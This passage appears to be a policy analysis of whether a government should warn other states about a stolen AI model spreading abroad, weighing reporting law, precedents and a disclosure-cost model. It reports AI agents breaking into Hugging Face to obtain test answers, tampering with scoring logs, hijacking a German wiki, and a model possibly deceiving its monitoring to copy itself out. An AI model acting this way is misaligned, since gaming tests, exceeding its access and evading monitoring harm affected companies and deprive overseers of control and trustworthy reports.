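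*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries over a period in which the incentives to report changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused most on those from affected countries, so a government that reported meningitis could make travel harder for its citizens. From 1996, an international group gave governments a reason to report serious outbreaks by offering subsidised vaccines to countries that did.

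While only the Saudi rule applied, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After the vaccine programme began, the share rose by about six points a year relative to the same trend. The researchers used measles as a comparison because neither policy affected it. Measured against measles, the fall shrank to about three points, with weak evidence for it, while the rise held up. The study is therefore better evidence that rewards encourage reporting than that punishment prevents it. WHO also introduced a standard way of reporting meningitis around the same time, which explains some of the rise, and the researchers caution that they cannot prove cause and effect.

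The most useful finding for an origin state is that most of the countries that stopped reporting cases lay outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Reporting fell much less inside the belt, and the researchers suggest that these countries could not credibly claim to have no cases. Governments seem to hide what they think they can hide, as one would expect if fear of exposure deters them from hiding things.

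*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) uses a game-theoretic model to examine "preemptive sanctions", which other countries impose because they fear an outbreak, without waiting for a report. These sanctions can strengthen the incentive to report, though they look unfair, because they reduce what a country saves by staying silent. If a country loses 100 by reporting and nothing by staying silent, silence saves it 100. If it loses 60 from suspicion alone, silence saves it only 40. The bans on Malawi and Mozambique worked this way. They hurt countries with nothing to report, but every government in the region could see from them how little protection silence offers.

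### Owning up compared with being found out

Psychologists and communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own failure before anyone else can. They usually study it by giving two groups the same story of wrongdoing and varying only who reveals it. The difference between the groups' opinions is a small-scale version of R.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six such experiments on 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician who had accepted a forbidden donation, or a doctor who had neglected a patient. In the main experiment, they rated the politician's trustworthiness from 1 to 9. The average was 3.8 when an oversight committee revealed the donation, 4.8 when the politician revealed it himself, and 5.6 when he also explained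 why he had come forward.

Across all six experiments, owning up to a failure, rather than having someone else reveal it, raised trust modestly. The correlation was 0.13, so who revealed the failure accounted for less than 2% of the variation in trust ratings. Explaining the decision to confess, or how the problem came to light, raised trust by about as much again. An origin state could tell the host states how the developer noticed the data transfer and why the government chose to call, without revealing anything about the model.

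Other experiments suggest that the benefit of disclosing a failure depends on the circumstances. In *An experimental study into the effects of self disclosure*, a company that revealed its own failure kept more of its customers' trust when the failure was a moral one, but gained nothing when the problem was a harmful product. A stolen model looks more like a harmful product, unless the developer had ignored warnings about its security. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that disclosure was effective when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. That condition rarely holds for foreign ministries, which nearly always assume that a message is meant to persuade them.

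Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well in every culture. Six pairs is a very small sample, but an official should still hesitate before applying results from Canadian students to a rival government's security council. The students also had nothing at stake. A host state's ministers have their own intelligence reports, and may stay angry about the copies however politely they are told.

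Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people who own up seem more credible when others were unlikely to discover the truth. This weakens the case for relying on fear of exposure to produce candour. A state that calls its neighbours an hour before a newspaper publishes the story will get little credit, because everyone can see why it called. Calling while the copies are still unnoticed, as they are in the hypothetical, gives the neighbours a better reason to believe its next message.

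### Whether other states remember

The longest-lasting part of R depends on governments judging a state by its past conduct, and political scientists disagree about how much they do. Most of the dispute concerns reputations for resolve, a state's willingness to fight or stand firm. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), and Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argued that leaders in a crisis pay little attention to how an opponent behaved in earlier ones. Press studied Nazi decisions in the 1930s and American decisions during the Cold War, and found no sign that leaders predicted their opponents' behaviour from a record of backing down. The leaders looked instead at the opponent's military power and what it had at stake.

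If a host state judges each warning by whether the origin state has a reason to lie at the time, and not by its past honesty, then being found to have hidden an event will do the origin state little harm once that crisis has passed.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that the sceptics set up a false choice between reputation and interests, because observers learn about a state's interests partly from its past actions. They also object to looking for reputation only in crises. States with strong reputations tend not to be challenged, so the cases in which reputation matters most never become crises for historians to study. When they examined how disputes begin, they found that states that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. Their War on the Rocks article, *What American Credibility Myth?*, points to further evidence from alliances, separatist conflicts,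 sovereign debt and economic sanctions, and to studies that found reputations for honesty.

One of the sceptics replied in War on the Rocks that a state's record probably does influence potential adversaries, but rejected the simpler claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both accept that past conduct can be informative and disagree about how far it predicts behaviour in a different situation.

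Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument is the stronger one for hidden AI incidents. A state's decision to fight depends heavily on the place and the stakes, so an old retreat may be a poor guide to the next war. But whether it reports failures at its AI companies depends on its laws, its officials and its relations with those companies, all of which change slowly. If a ministry concealed one incident and calls about another model a year later, a host state would be foolish to ignore the concealment. The penalty should be much smaller in unrelated matters, so a country caught hiding the theft of model weights may have trouble negotiating an AI agreement but probably not a fishing treaty.

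### When fear of exposure is not enough

The argument for early warning is that the event may become public anyway, and a state that discloses it first avoids R. This persuades only a government that expects to bear R itself.

A leader may expect to leave office before the event is exposed. Suppose the chance of exposure is 10% a month and an election is three months away. The chance of exposure before the election is 27%, but over two years it is 92%. A leader who is sure of losing the election might reasonably see the secret as the next government's problem. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* notes that scholars increasingly find that reputations attach to states as well as to individual leaders, so exposure would still harm the country's reputation after the leader has gone.

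Leaving office protects a minister less than it seems to. A new government has a strong motive to publish what its predecessor hid, because it can blame the other party and start with a clean record. The officials who handled the secret usually stay in their posts and may not want to face an inquiry on behalf of a retired minister. These officials can make an honest decision more likely by giving their advice in writing and dating it. Written advice works poorly in a country where one party has ruled for decades and nobody expects an inquiry.

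The origin state can also deny blame. If the model's weights are public, it can argue that anyone might have launched the copies. If the model is closed, it can say that the developer never told it. A plausible denial lowers R, so a government that feels sure of having one has less to fear. But in this hypothetical the developer has already called the government, and both have records of the call. A host state that seizes a working copy may also recognise the model. If the denial proves false, the government has lied as well as kept silent, as Beijing's officials learned when the number of cases rose ninefold in a day. Foreign governments can also stop believing the origin state without proof that would satisfy a court.

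The objection from Omicron is harder to answer. If other states punish a country for reporting, the country is certain to suffer immediately, whereas if it stays silent it may never be exposed. AI companies may draw the same conclusion from the events of 2026, when the European Commission questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI, even though Anthropic had found and announced its models' break-ins itself.

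Punishment for the event itself weakens the case for speaking first only if the state has a good chance of keeping the secret for ever. If the event is likely to come out, a silent state will suffer the same punishment later, plus R. A private warning can reduce the risk of a ban, because a host government under no public pressure can respond more calmly. Host states can also help by promising assistance to whoever reports, as the vaccine programme did for meningitis. South Africa had no such promise in 2021, and a government with a spreading AI system may not have one either.

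A large penalty can also discourage governments from looking for incidents. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that a country with little reason to report outbreaks will not run an effective surveillance system. Similarly, a ministry that fears having to disclose an incident might prefer that its AI companies didn't search their logs too carefully. Claiming ignorance is a weak defence when foreign victims and researchers can search their own records, but failing to search can delay a warning by months. States that want early warnings should reserve the heaviest penalties for governments that knew and stayed silent, and be more lenient with those that discover an incident late but report it at once.

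### Putting a size on R

Most of these losses have no market price, so the official can measure R against D. The official sets the state's loss from announcing the event publicly today at 100 points, then estimates how many extra points the state would lose if another government exposed it. The figures below are judgements, like the earlier estimates of p.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
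| Assumptions | An ally finds the copies within days, and they have harmed nobody | The rival reveals them after several months, and the government admits that it knew | A foreign hospital suffers an attack that a warning could have prevented, and the government had denied any involvement |
| Doubt about later warnings | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| Late or conditional help | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Retaliation and compensation | 5 | 30 | 120 |
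| Losses at home | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Exposure penalty (R) | 20 | 100 | 300 |

Judging by the precedents, the official should start near the middle of the range and move far from it only for good reasons. Retaliation against the Soviet Union was mild and China's economy recovered quickly, so a figure in the thousands would be hard to defend. But Soviet conduct created doubt about the country's assurances that has carried over to Russia's, which makes a figure near zero just as implausible. The domestic row needs the most care because the ministers who approve the estimate are the ones who would lose their jobs, so the official should ask someone outside the government's inner circle to fill it in.

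R also tends to rise with p, the chance of exposure. An attack on a foreign hospital would bring in investigators and make the host state angrier when the investigators found the culprit. The official should therefore pair each value of R with the value of p from the same scenario. Combining the low estimate of p with the high estimate of R would describe an unlikely situation.

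## Checking what law and agreements already require

No treaty specifically requires a government to warn others about a spreading AI system. The official still needs to check older rules about dangers that cross borders, which may apply, and the developer's own reporting duties, possibly to a foreign regulator. A reporting deadline can decide part of the question early, because a government can't plan to keep the theft secret for six months if the developer has to report it abroad within five days.

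### The duty to warn of a known danger

The leading case on warning other states concerns sea mines. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, never established who had laid the mines. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, it still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the approaching ships. Albania denied knowing, but the judges inferred its knowledge from the close watch it kept on the channel.

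The judges based the duty on elementary considerations of humanity, on the freedom of shipping, and on the principle that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The duty therefore depends on what the state knows. In the hypothetical, the origin state gained this knowledge when the developer telephoned. The official's notes of the call would prove it, whereas the British lawyers had to infer the state's knowledge from evidence about lookout posts.

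The court also found unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. An origin state that broke into foreign servers to delete the copies would be in a similar position, but it would have less of an excuse because the host states have done nothing wrong.

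The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a broader duty in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state, including those with a small chance of causing disaster. In an emergency, the state where the activity takes place must notify the states likely to be affected without delay and by the fastest means it has. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but must still share as much as it can. A state could give a warning under these articles without disclosing anything about how the model works.

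### Whether the duty covers software and private companies

A state can be responsible for failing to warn others about a model that a private company built, even though it is not normally responsible for what the company or a thief does. Albania, for example, lost its case although the court did not find that it had laid the mines. The Commission's articles also cover private activities on a state's territory.

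A bigger obstacle is that the articles may not cover some harm caused by software. The Commission limited them to harm that comes about through an activity's "physical consequences", mainly to keep out disputes over economic policy. A copy that shuts down a hospital's equipment arguably has physical consequences, but one that empties bank accounts probably doesn't. The articles are also not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly has only commended them to governments. However, the International Court of Justice treats the underlying duty to prevent serious environmental harm as binding on every state.

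Governments disagree about how far such duties extend to computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that a state must take reasonable steps when it knows someone is using its territory for seriously harmful cyber operations. Britain and Israel doubt that this is binding law yet, and a 2015 UN report endorsed it only as a voluntary norm. Even supporters of the duty usually describe it as a duty to stop the operation, which is not quite the same as a duty to tell others about it.

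The comparison with the mines is also weaker because they were in Albania's own waters, while the copies are on other states' territory. *Corfu Channel* therefore applies most directly to a host state that learns its servers are being used to attack a neighbour. The origin state could argue that nothing harmful is happening within its borders any more. The host states could reply that the model was developed and stored within those borders, and that no other government knows about the danger.

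State practice gives the host states little support. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 disrupted British hospitals and hit computers in about 150 countries, using an attack method that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. No government is known to have brought a legal claim against the United States for failing to warn it. That is only one case, and Microsoft had already issued a security update, but it suggests that governments don't yet treat silence about escaped software as a breach of law.

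An official could reasonably argue that there is a legal duty to warn a host state if the copies threatened lives there and its government could do something about it. The argument is much weaker for 14 quiet copies on rented servers, but it would become stronger if investigators found one of them inside a hospital's network.

### What triggers a nuclear or health notification

Governments have written clearer rules for radiation and disease. Both sets of rules require a warning before anyone abroad has come to harm.

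The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It covers accidents at the facilities of a state or of companies under its jurisdiction. The state must notify others if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if a release across a border could affect another state's radiological safety. It must "forthwith" give the states that may be affected the nature, time and exact location of the accident, either directly or through the IAEA. This duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may choose to report them.

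The convention doesn't define how much radiation would matter, so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement and faces no penalty for getting it wrong. But if an AI treaty copied the convention's trigger, the official would have little room for doubt, because the weights have left, have crossed three borders, and could matter for the safety of other states.

Health rules once relied on a short list of diseases. When SARS appeared in 2002, the international regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report a new illness. Governments adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, partly in response. They kept a list of four diseases that a state must always report, namely smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, health officials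 ask four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The state has up to 48 hours to complete its assessment. If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment.

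If we replace "public health" with "safety", the answers to at least two of the questions are clearly yes in the hypothetical. The copies have done no serious damage so far, but their appearance is unusual and they have already spread internationally. The fourth answer is probably yes too, since host states might ban the developer's products. The fourth question is a surprising one to include, because fear of a ban tempts governments to stay silent, yet here the risk of a ban is a reason to report.

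The regulations also give governments less to gain from staying silent, because a rumour is enough for WHO to start asking questions. WHO may use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists and other states, and may keep a source confidential where there is good reason. It then asks the government to verify the report, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

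A rule that requires notification when two of four answers are "yes" will produce false alarms. The health regulations limit the harm by having the state notify only WHO. WHO generally doesn't pass the notice on to other governments until it has confirmed international spread or sees a need for immediate measures. No organisation has this role for AI incidents, so a government using the same four questions would have to call other governments directly, and a false alarm would do it more harm.

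### What developers have to tell governments

These duties help only if the government knows about the event. In the hypothetical the developer called, but it may not have had to.

In the United States, the duty to report comes from state law. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) found at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI system breaks out. Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and give federal officials emergency powers to intervene, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). In September, six large technology companies signed a White House accord that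 commits them to controls and audits, which differ from a duty to report.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". New York and Illinois have passed laws with essentially the same definition, but these take effect only at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, adds fixed deadlines.

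| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody in particular |
| Whether exfiltration alone is enough | Yes under the code, disputed under the Act | No, it must result in death or bodily injury | No clear duty |
| Deadline | Five days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
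| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

The code gives developers ten days to report a death and less time to report stolen weights. The deadline runs from when the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, so it can't wait until it is certain. The developer must report the chain of events, its response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

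A report to California might also never reach a foreign government. The state's Attorney General or emergency office may pass it to the federal government but does not have to, and must first consider trade secrets and national security. The fifteen-day deadline is also slow for a spreading system. If the copies double every two days, there would be about 180 times as many by the deadline.

Small models may be exempt. California's duty covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, although the EU can also designate smaller ones. A model small enough to run on television boxes would probably fall below both thresholds, even though it would be the hardest kind to remove.

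No reporting duty helps when the developer hasn't noticed anything. OpenAI hadn't when Hugging Face published its notice, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). A developer that does notice may still be slow to tell those affected. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

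### How a requirement of harm leaves exfiltration unreported

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is exfiltrating or tampering with a model's weights, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over a billion dollars of damage. The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

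The copies in the hypothetical have injured nobody, so the theft of the weights isn't reportable in California. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition. If the model tricked the developer's monitoring and copied itself out, the last category might apply. But the developer doesn't know whether a person or the model took the weights, so it can't tell whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a report is supposed to produce this kind of information, and that a law should not require it beforehand.

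The law bars the developer from punishing staff responsible for assessing catastrophic risks if they take evidence of a specific and substantial danger from such a risk to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. A government could therefore hear about a theft that the company had no duty to report.

The AI Act has a similar gap. It defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code treats exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition prevails where the two conflict. The Commission has said that serious incidents include such breaches. Its guidelines show how it intends to enforce the law, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice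 can settle the question.

Waiting for harm before requiring a report has some advantages. A developer can tell more easily whether somebody has died than whether a model has become more dangerous, and regulators don't have to read about every suspicious download. Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia, quoted by UVA Darden, also warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily. This is a good argument against heavy penalties for late or incomplete reports, but a weaker one against a duty to report stolen weights, since such thefts should be rare and a first notice can be very short. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short first notice, with a fuller report once the emergency is over, and would require it for model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt.

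### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

The intrusion at Hugging Face has become the test case for these definitions. OpenAI informed the AI Office, and the dispute is about whether it had to.

Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably doesn't qualify under the definition California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was injured, so it could qualify only as deception. The agents did bypass restrictions to get test answers, but they may have just been using every available means of solving the task, and at the time the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it. The test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably meets that part of the definition. The requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the incident caused little financial loss and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

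The log tampering that METR and Redwood Research later found somewhat strengthens the case for deception, although it was aimed at the scoring software. It does not help settle the question of catastrophic risk.

In Europe, the argument against a duty to report starts from an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty applies to models on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also think the law doesn't cover testing because of the exemption. Fischer and Presta add that the attack arguably didn't cause any of the harms the Act lists.

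Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues instead that this incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. The law offers some support for this. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing, although nobody knows how that applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased, so the exemption might cover only part of what happened.

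The case for a duty is stronger on whether the exemption applies than on whether the harm fits the definition. Lawmakers who left real-world testing out of the exemption seem unlikely to have wanted to excuse an attack on a real company, but a preamble can't add a new kind of harm to the definition. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's inquiry as raising the same question about models that escape from testing.

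Harm is harder to establish in the case of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, because nobody stole anything or demonstrated measurable damage. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* observes that even the code sets no obvious deadline for reporting such behaviour. The model's status matters in the hypothetical for the same reasons. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the testing exemption is irrelevant and the dispute is only about harm. If it was still a research model, the developer could dispute the harm and also claim the exemption.

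### A framework that escalates before harm occurs

The laws above tell developers when to report to their regulators. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask when an incident needs an international response. Their framework, which they compared with the law as it stood in April 2026, has eight criteria:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
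3. The incident involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the exfiltration of weights, or the developer's loss of control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor judges them together.
5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, and the harm is severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale).
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
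7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness other countries or developers may share.

An incident is classed as "escalate", which means that states must coordinate, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help, or "discard". Any incident that meets the third criterion is classed as "escalate" automatically, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Gomez and colleagues modelled this rule on the diseases that states must always report to WHO. They consider it justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that a developer may see its model's weights leave but is unlikely to see what happens afterwards.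 If the developer must wait for proof of harm, it may be too late to stop that harm.

The team tested the framework on ten documented incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked espionage with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm among chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian-linked seeding of AI training data with disinformation |
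| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, and less well on slow or scattered harms. The team rated both the deepfakes and the psychological harm as "escalate", although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both results depended on judging many small harms together, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that another assessor might have decided differently.

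None of the ten incidents involved stolen weights, so the test provides little evidence about the trigger that matters most to the official. The same team both designed and applied the framework. The team also reports that under current law in California, exfiltration counts if it causes death, injury or property damage, but the mention of property comes from the section on whistleblowers. The duty to report is therefore narrower than the team suggests, which strengthens its criticism.

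In the hypothetical, the framework's result is "escalate", because the developer has matched its files on several foreign servers, which means the weights have been exfiltrated. Without the third criterion, which treats exfiltration as urgent in itself, the copies would probably get only an "alert", since they have crossed borders but done no severe harm.

If a human thief steals the weights and copies them by hand, however, an assessor who reads the first criterion strictly might decide that AI did not cause the incident and discard it before reaching the third. The team can't have intended this, since it lists exfiltration as a reason to escalate at once, but the wording should be clarified before an official has to use it. The third criterion may also be too broad, because the theft of a weak or outdated model would count as exfiltration even though it hardly meets the team's own condition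 that severe harm is likely. The official should treat "escalate" as a strong reason to warn the host states, but check how capable the model is before accepting that result as final.

### What breaking a duty adds to the cost of silence

An origin state that breaks a duty to warn faces worse consequences if its silence is discovered than it would without that duty. A host state can demand compensation for harm that a warning would have prevented, and it can lawfully suspend some of its own obligations in response, which makes retaliation easier to defend. The origin state will also find it harder to persuade its allies that the retaliation is unfair, because it broke the law.

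The extra penalty for breaching a legal duty is probably modest. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority. Albania accepted it for the Corfu dispute and lost, but did not settle the compensation until the 1990s. Retaliation and compensation made up 30 points of the middle estimate of the exposure penalty, R. An official who found a clear breach might raise that figure to 45 or 50, but should keep it at 30 if the duty is only arguable.

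The developer's duties may matter more, because they affect the chance of exposure. Suppose the company in the hypothetical has signed the EU's code. If it became aware of the theft on Tuesday, its report to the AI Office is due by Sunday, and national authorities may receive a copy. If there is a 50% chance that the report reaches a host government that acts on it, the middle estimate of exposure rises from 40% to 70%:

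p = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

The origin state could order the company to say nothing. The company would then risk a fine in Europe, and more of its employees would learn that the government was hiding something. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the company has less reason to welcome such an order. The official should ask on the first day which reports the company must file abroad and when they are due.

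Some origin states have stronger duties to each other. Within the EU, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires national authorities to inform other affected member states of significant incidents at the companies it covers, which include cloud providers. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has members on several continents, allows, but does not require, a government to share information about a crime with another government without being asked. An origin state outside the EU whose stolen model has harmed nobody probably has no binding duty to warn other states.

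Having no legal duty to warn protects a state less than its lawyers may hope. The Soviet Union was not bound by any nuclear notification treaty in April 1986, and China had no duty to report SARS, yet both suffered an exposure penalty. Nearly all of it came from people who had wanted a warning and didn't much care whether a treaty required one.

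## Weighing disclosure against silence

If no law settles the matter, the official has to compare the certain loss from disclosure with the uncertain loss from silence, which could be zero or could be larger than the loss from disclosure. The official already has rough estimates of the chance of exposure, p, and the exposure penalty, R, on a scale where announcing the event publicly today is a loss of 100 points. The official also needs to estimate the value of foreign help.

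### Building the rule

Let B be the damage that the origin state expects to avoid through foreign help. B equals the chance that help comes and works, multiplied by the damage it would prevent. If there is a 50% chance that foreign police will shut down the remaining copies, and doing so would prevent 40 points of damage, B is 20.

A state that discloses pays the disclosure cost, D, and gains B:

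cost of disclosure = D − B

A state that stays silent pays nothing if nobody finds out. If others do find out, it pays D anyway, because the event is now known, and R as well:

expected cost of silence = p × (D + R)

Disclosure is the cheaper choice when D − B is smaller than p × (D + R). Dividing both sides by D + R gives the rule:

disclose when p > (D − B) ÷ (D + R)

The right-hand side is the chance of exposure above which a state loses more on average by staying silent than by disclosing. More foreign help or a heavier penalty for exposure lowers this threshold, and greater losses from disclosure raise it.

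The SARS outbreak gives some support to the assumption that exposure also brings D. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, so early secrecy did not spare the country the usual losses. Many of those guests would also have stayed away if China had reported the epidemic honestly, so the loss belongs in D, not R.

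The rule is only an illustration. Nobody can check it against past decisions about spreading AI systems, because no such decision is publicly known. It is useful mainly for showing what an official who recommends silence has to believe. If the threshold is 50%, the official has to believe that exposure is less likely than not, and colleagues can ask why.

### Three cases

In all three cases D is 100 and R is 60, which is halfway between the low and middle estimates of the exposure penalty.

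| | Contained at home | Some copies abroad | Foreign help decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided through help (B) | 0 | 20 | 150 |
| Chance of exposure (p) | 20% | 60% | Any |
| Cost of disclosure | 100 | 80 | −50 |
| Expected cost of silence | 32 | 96 | 0 or more |
| Threshold for p | 62.5% | 50% | Below zero |
| Cheaper choice | Silence | Disclosure | Disclosure |

In the first case, the developer has shut down every copy on servers within the origin state. Foreign governments have no help to offer, and few outsiders have any evidence of the event. Silence is much better for the state, and a heavier penalty would hardly change that. With p at 20%, R would have to exceed 400 for disclosure to be the better choice, but the high estimate was only 300. An argument that states should always disclose such events therefore needs a basis other than fear of exposure, such as the possibility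 that other developers may have the same security gap.

In the second case, some copies are out of the state's reach and foreigners have a good chance of tracing them. Disclosure is the better choice here only because of the exposure penalty. If R were zero, the loss would be 60 from silence and 80 from disclosure, and the threshold would rise to 80%. A government that expects other states to forgive concealment would therefore keep quiet, even though it thinks exposure is more likely than not.

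The third case might arise if copies on foreign servers were about to attack the origin state's power grid. Help from other states would outweigh all the harm from disclosure, so the state gains 50 points by asking for it. The official can skip estimating p and R, which would take time the state doesn't have.

### How delay makes silence look cheaper

Suppose the official in the second case stays silent for a month and then reconsiders. The host states will want to know why nobody told them earlier. If their anger about the delay makes the origin state lose another 40 points, it would now lose 100 + 40 − 20 = 120 points by admitting the event, but still 96 by staying silent. The threshold has risen from 50% to 75%. Silence is now the less damaging choice for the origin state, even though the copies are no less dangerous than before, and each further month is likely to make an admission more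 damaging.

If L is the extra cost of admitting late, the rule becomes:

disclose when p > (D + L − B) ÷ (D + R)

If other governments punish a late admission as heavily as exposure, L is also 60. The state then loses 140 for certain if it admits what happened. If it stays silent, it loses 160 if exposed but has a 40% chance of losing nothing. It would come forward only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 87.5%. If it had no foreign help to gain, it would never come forward, because admission would bring the full loss for certain and silence would offer a chance of avoiding it. Treating late admission and exposure alike, which governments may see as firmness about concealment, gives a state that is already hiding something a reason to continue.

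Economists have studied the same problem in domestic law. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows that offenders will report themselves only if the penalty they are sure to face for reporting is no higher than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. The paper recommends setting the penalty for reporting at or slightly below that product, so that people report but have no more reason than before to commit the offence. Its analysis also covers accidents, such as when a firm takes precautions against releasing a pollutant and then has to decide whether to report a release.

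In the second case, the expected loss is 96 points from silence and 80 from prompt disclosure. Other governments can therefore add up to 16 points for lateness before the state prefers to stay silent. The authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model can choose its penalties, but a state's loss from a late admission depends on the separate reactions of several governments, newspapers and courts, so no one can promise to keep the total added for lateness below 16.

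Leniency encourages cleanup as well as admission. Innes (1999) points out in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* that firms that report a violation clean up the damage every time, whereas firms that don't report it clean up only when an authority catches them. With a spreading AI system, the cleanup could matter far more than the punishment.

But if late admission carried no extra penalty, a government could wait to see whether anyone noticed and confess at the last moment. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, an article about disease reporting, suggests sanctions proportional to an outbreak's size when the country reports it, because they reward early reporting. Some penalty for lateness is therefore sensible, as long as it stays well below the penalty for exposure. The lateness penalty can be heavier for a confession made just before a newspaper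 publishes the story. With exposure 95% likely, the expected penalty for silence is 152 points, so even an extra 60 points for lateness would not keep the state from confessing.

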